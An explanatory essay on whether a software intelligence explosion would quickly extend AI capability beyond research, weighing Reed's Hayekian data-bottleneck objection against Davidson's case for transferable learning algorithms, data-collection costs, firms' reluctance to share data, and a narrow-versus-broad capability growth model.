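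*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives some evidence that simulators can generalise, at least among digital tasks. A model trained to predict how a computer would respond to typed commands improved its score on that task from 32.8 to 47.0. It also improved at simulating software projects (by 11.5 points), web searches (11.8) and calls to outside tools (5.0), though this stage of training included none of them. This is weaker evidence about simulating people, such as customers, because their responses don't follow programmed rules as a computer's do.

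Reed's more fundamental objection comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people who reveal it only through what they do. Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises had already made the point in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Applied to AI, the argument means that no simulator, however good, could work out whether people will buy a new product, because the answer doesn't exist until somebody offers it to them.

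This is a good argument that an AI can't predict everything from inside a data centre, but a weaker argument that greater skill wouldn't help. Human entrepreneurs don't know what will sell either, but the good ones are better at deciding what to try and when to give up. Reed's own example is the board game Twilight Imperium, in which his careful plans fail within minutes of meeting real opponents. Yet an experienced player would usually beat a beginner at a table of strangers whose plans neither of them knows. The Hayekian point implies that even a superintelligence would have to run real trials, but it could still choose them well and need fewer than a person does.

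### Would a better learning algorithm work everywhere?

In the Forethought essay, Davidson agrees that trained networks transfer badly from one field to another, but argues that the algorithms that train them transfer well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savannah, and people now use it for string theory. So the explosion would only have to produce an AI that could learn a new job from about as much experience as a person needs, and the lab could supply that experience afterwards.

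AlphaZero is the weakest of these examples, because board games suit self-play unusually well. Transformer mentions a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of self-driving cars, which developers improved through similar repeated practice. This took decades, compared with hours for AlphaZero, because safety and practical limits slowed each round.

The Transformer architecture has worked in a wide range of fields, but developers still needed a lot of data in each. Patel wrote in a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay that millions of hours of demonstrations had not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended tasks, whereas a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours. The Transformer example shows that a learning algorithm can work in an unfamiliar field, but Davidson's argument also requires it to work there with little data.

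Human learning is his best evidence, because people learn from little data in nearly every field. This evidence may be slightly misleading, since people invented writing, mathematics and modern jobs, and tended to keep the versions that others could learn. But an AI would be learning the same jobs from the same manuals.

Reed objects that evolution selected a learning algorithm on a huge variety of real problems, and that without similar variety, researchers in a data centre would have no good way to judge which of two algorithms was better. He quotes Herbie Bradley's warning not to "model AI labs as a black box separate from the world". Davidson replies that a lab can deliberately test whether an algorithm transfers to unfamiliar tasks, whereas evolution never tested humans on tasks such as string theory. The lab could develop an algorithm on coding and maths, then try it on World of Warcraft,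 accounting software and government IT systems, and finally on a few real-world tasks. If the algorithm did badly, the researchers would change it and try again.

Davidson has the stronger argument about variety. To compare learning algorithms, a lab needs many different problems but not much data on each, and it already has thousands of digital tasks as well as historical records from real fields. However, digital tasks tend to share the same convenient features. If a lab tests an algorithm on 50 kinds of task that all return a score within an hour, the algorithm might pass every test even if it can't connect a decision with its consequences a year later. To find the fault, the lab would have to wait for slow results or reconstruct old cases in enough detail to learn from them.

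Like Reed, Patel doubts that automated researchers that learn poorly themselves would find such an algorithm. But inventors often build things that can do what they can't. The programmers of the first superhuman chess computer could not have beaten the world champion themselves.

### How long would it take to collect the data?

Even an excellent learner would need some experience of each job. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would provide about 333 years of recorded work for each occupation, which he rounds to 300, or about eight 40-year careers.

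The project would probably be affordable. At 40 hours a week, each occupation would supply roughly 690,000 hours. If the economy had 1,000 distinct occupations, the project would need a million people, and paying them $20 an hour on top of their normal wages would cost about $14 billion. But Patel says that even millions of hours were not enough for robots, so the plan makes sense only if the explosion has already produced a much better learning algorithm.

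Recording more people for a short time also captures common events better than rare ones. An emergency that each worker faces once in a 40-year career would appear about eight times in the recordings. One that happens once in every 1,000 years of work would have a 72% chance of not appearing at all. Simulators can fill some of these gaps, and pilots already use them to practise engine failures. But many firms value experienced staff who have seen unusual problems that nobody thought to simulate.

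Outcomes that take years to appear are a bigger difficulty. The recordings would show a manager choosing whom to hire, but not how the new employee was doing two years later. Recording 10,000 managers for four months wouldn't help. Existing records might help, because companies keep years of emails, plans and results. But there are no old records for something new. *Transformer* gives the extreme example of waiting 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

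The AI would also need to try the work itself. Experienced workers rarely make beginners' mistakes, so watching them gives few examples of how to recover from them. For skills specific to one role, Davidson expects AI to shadow the person doing the job, as an apprentice would. He recognises that this would be slower than pooling recordings from 1,000 people.

AI could gather experience much faster once it was good enough for firms to use. The 333 years in Davidson's estimate are about 83,000 working days, so 83,000 copies of a model could do that much work in one day. Patel expects learning from deployment to become the main way AI improves, but with diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a lot and the next 1,000 less, while the millionth might learn nothing important that the others hadn't. AI could therefore learn to handle common situations within days, while situations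 that are rare or slow to play out would remain a problem.

AI can't yet learn on the job from small amounts of varied experience. Patel's example of a system that does learn in use is Cursor's code-completion model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. An AI learning how a single company works would have far less to learn from. In December 2025, Patel guessed that it might be another five to ten years before AI could learn on the job as well as people do. A software intelligence explosion could shorten that if AIs doing the research made faster progress on the problem than people have.

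Reed also reports Bradley's point that some demand for new data could remain even afterwards, because AI may change the tasks in the economy. For example, recordings of accountants made this year would be less useful once AI did most of today's accounting and clients started asking for something else.

### Will firms share what they know?

Davidson's bigger worry is that organisations will refuse to provide the data. A company's private records may give it an advantage, and an AI trained on them could end up working for its competitors. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote* quotes the investor Sarah Guo, who thinks the most valuable work left for other companies is difficult work that can be judged only with a firm's private data. Even a smarter model would need the firm's permission to see that data.

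One solution is for an AI company to pay firms for their data. Davidson argues that data from many firms could create far more value in an AI than the firms could earn separately, so the company could offer each firm more than its expected future profits, perhaps in its own shares.

A deal could still fail even if everyone would gain from it. In the Forethought newsletter, Davidson imagines three sandwich companies that each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company takes $4 of that because it has become the scarce resource. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, half of what they made before. So if all three were about to sell for $3 each, any one of them could make more by holding out for $4. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. Real companies could sign agreements that take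 effect only if everybody joins, though competition law might prevent this.

He puts more weight on arrangements that keep the data private. An AI company could train a separate version of its model on one firm's records and let only that firm use it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that two Stanford professors have raised $110 million for Noeri, a startup that aims to build many small models using the data of separate organisations. Keeping the data separate protects each firm, but a lesson learned at one hospital doesn't automatically reach the next, so learning takes longer than it would with pooled data.

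Davidson guesses that within a year of a software intelligence explosion, AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries, because firms that held out would struggle against rivals that didn't. This seems plausible for software or marketing, but less so for courts, public hospitals and government departments, which don't compete in the same way and which Davidson leaves out of the guess. He also acknowledges that employees may resist being replaced and that heavily regulated industries could face legal delays.

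Reed draws a different lesson, that organisations with valuable data have much more power than they realise. He gives Ukraine as an example of a data holder already using this power. An AI company could avoid asking anyone for data by building its own factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. It would then be limited by how fast it could build and run real businesses, so Reed counts this as a version of his argument.

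### Fast research and slower progress elsewhere

Cunningham and colleagues show how Reed and Davidson could both be partly right. They divide capability into a narrow kind, which helps to improve algorithms, and a broad kind, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so their condition for accelerating algorithmic progress is the same as before, but with narrow capability in place of overall capability. A shortage of data about hospitals or law firms could therefore have no effect on algorithmic progress.

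For broad capability to accelerate as well, the condition has an extra term:

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) · ε(C₁,A) + (d log ε(C₂,A) / d log A) > 1

C₁ is narrow capability and C₂ is broad capability. The last term describes how the effect of better algorithms on broad capability changes as algorithms improve. It is negative if each improvement in algorithms raises broad capability by less than the one before.

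In an earlier example, the first two terms added up to 1.12, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raised its growth rate by about 9%. Suppose missing data also makes further algorithmic gains 20% less useful for broad capability with each doubling. After ten doublings, algorithms would be improving 2.3 times as fast as at the start, but broad capability would be improving only about a quarter as fast. The 20% is invented, but in this example any loss above 8% per doubling would make progress in broad capability slow down while algorithmic progress sped up.

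Reed in effect argues that this last term is negative. Davidson thinks it might be negative for a while, because skills outside AI research could improve much more slowly during the explosion. But he also expects the explosion to produce a learning algorithm that makes the missing data much easier to replace. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system working to raise benchmark scores might discover a very sample-efficient algorithm that keeps learning after deployment, and so turn narrow progress into broad progress. But they also think AI agents might be better at steady improvements than at finding a breakthrough of this kind.

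So even if Reed's argument is correct, it doesn't rule out a software intelligence explosion. It mainly limits what else the resulting AI could do at first. A "narrow" AI could still do a great deal, perhaps even make breakthroughs in computational chemistry, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

### What would show who is right?

Most of the experiments on reinforcement learning don't test Davidson's main claim. They measure how well a trained network performs in an unfamiliar setting, and he already expects it to perform badly there. A better test would measure how quickly the model improves in that setting. A lab could keep all detailed data on one occupation out of training, then give the model the same manuals, supervision and practice as a new employee. It could repeat this with each new generation of models.

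It would strongly favour Davidson's view if methods developed only on digital tasks steadily reduced the experience a model needed, and the trend extended to work with slow or ambiguous results. Reed's view would look better if every new occupation required its own large programme of recordings and environments, even as AI research got faster, or if models kept improving on a lab's internal tests of a job while the people who paid for the work saw little difference.

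Programming, where data is most plentiful, already shows signs of such a gap. Guo cites research on more than 100,000 developers in which coding agents raised the amount of code written by about 180%, but the amount of software shipped by only about 30%. This doesn't clearly support Reed, because firms may just be slow to review code or reorganise their work. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether the gap remains at firms that have already reorganised around AI.
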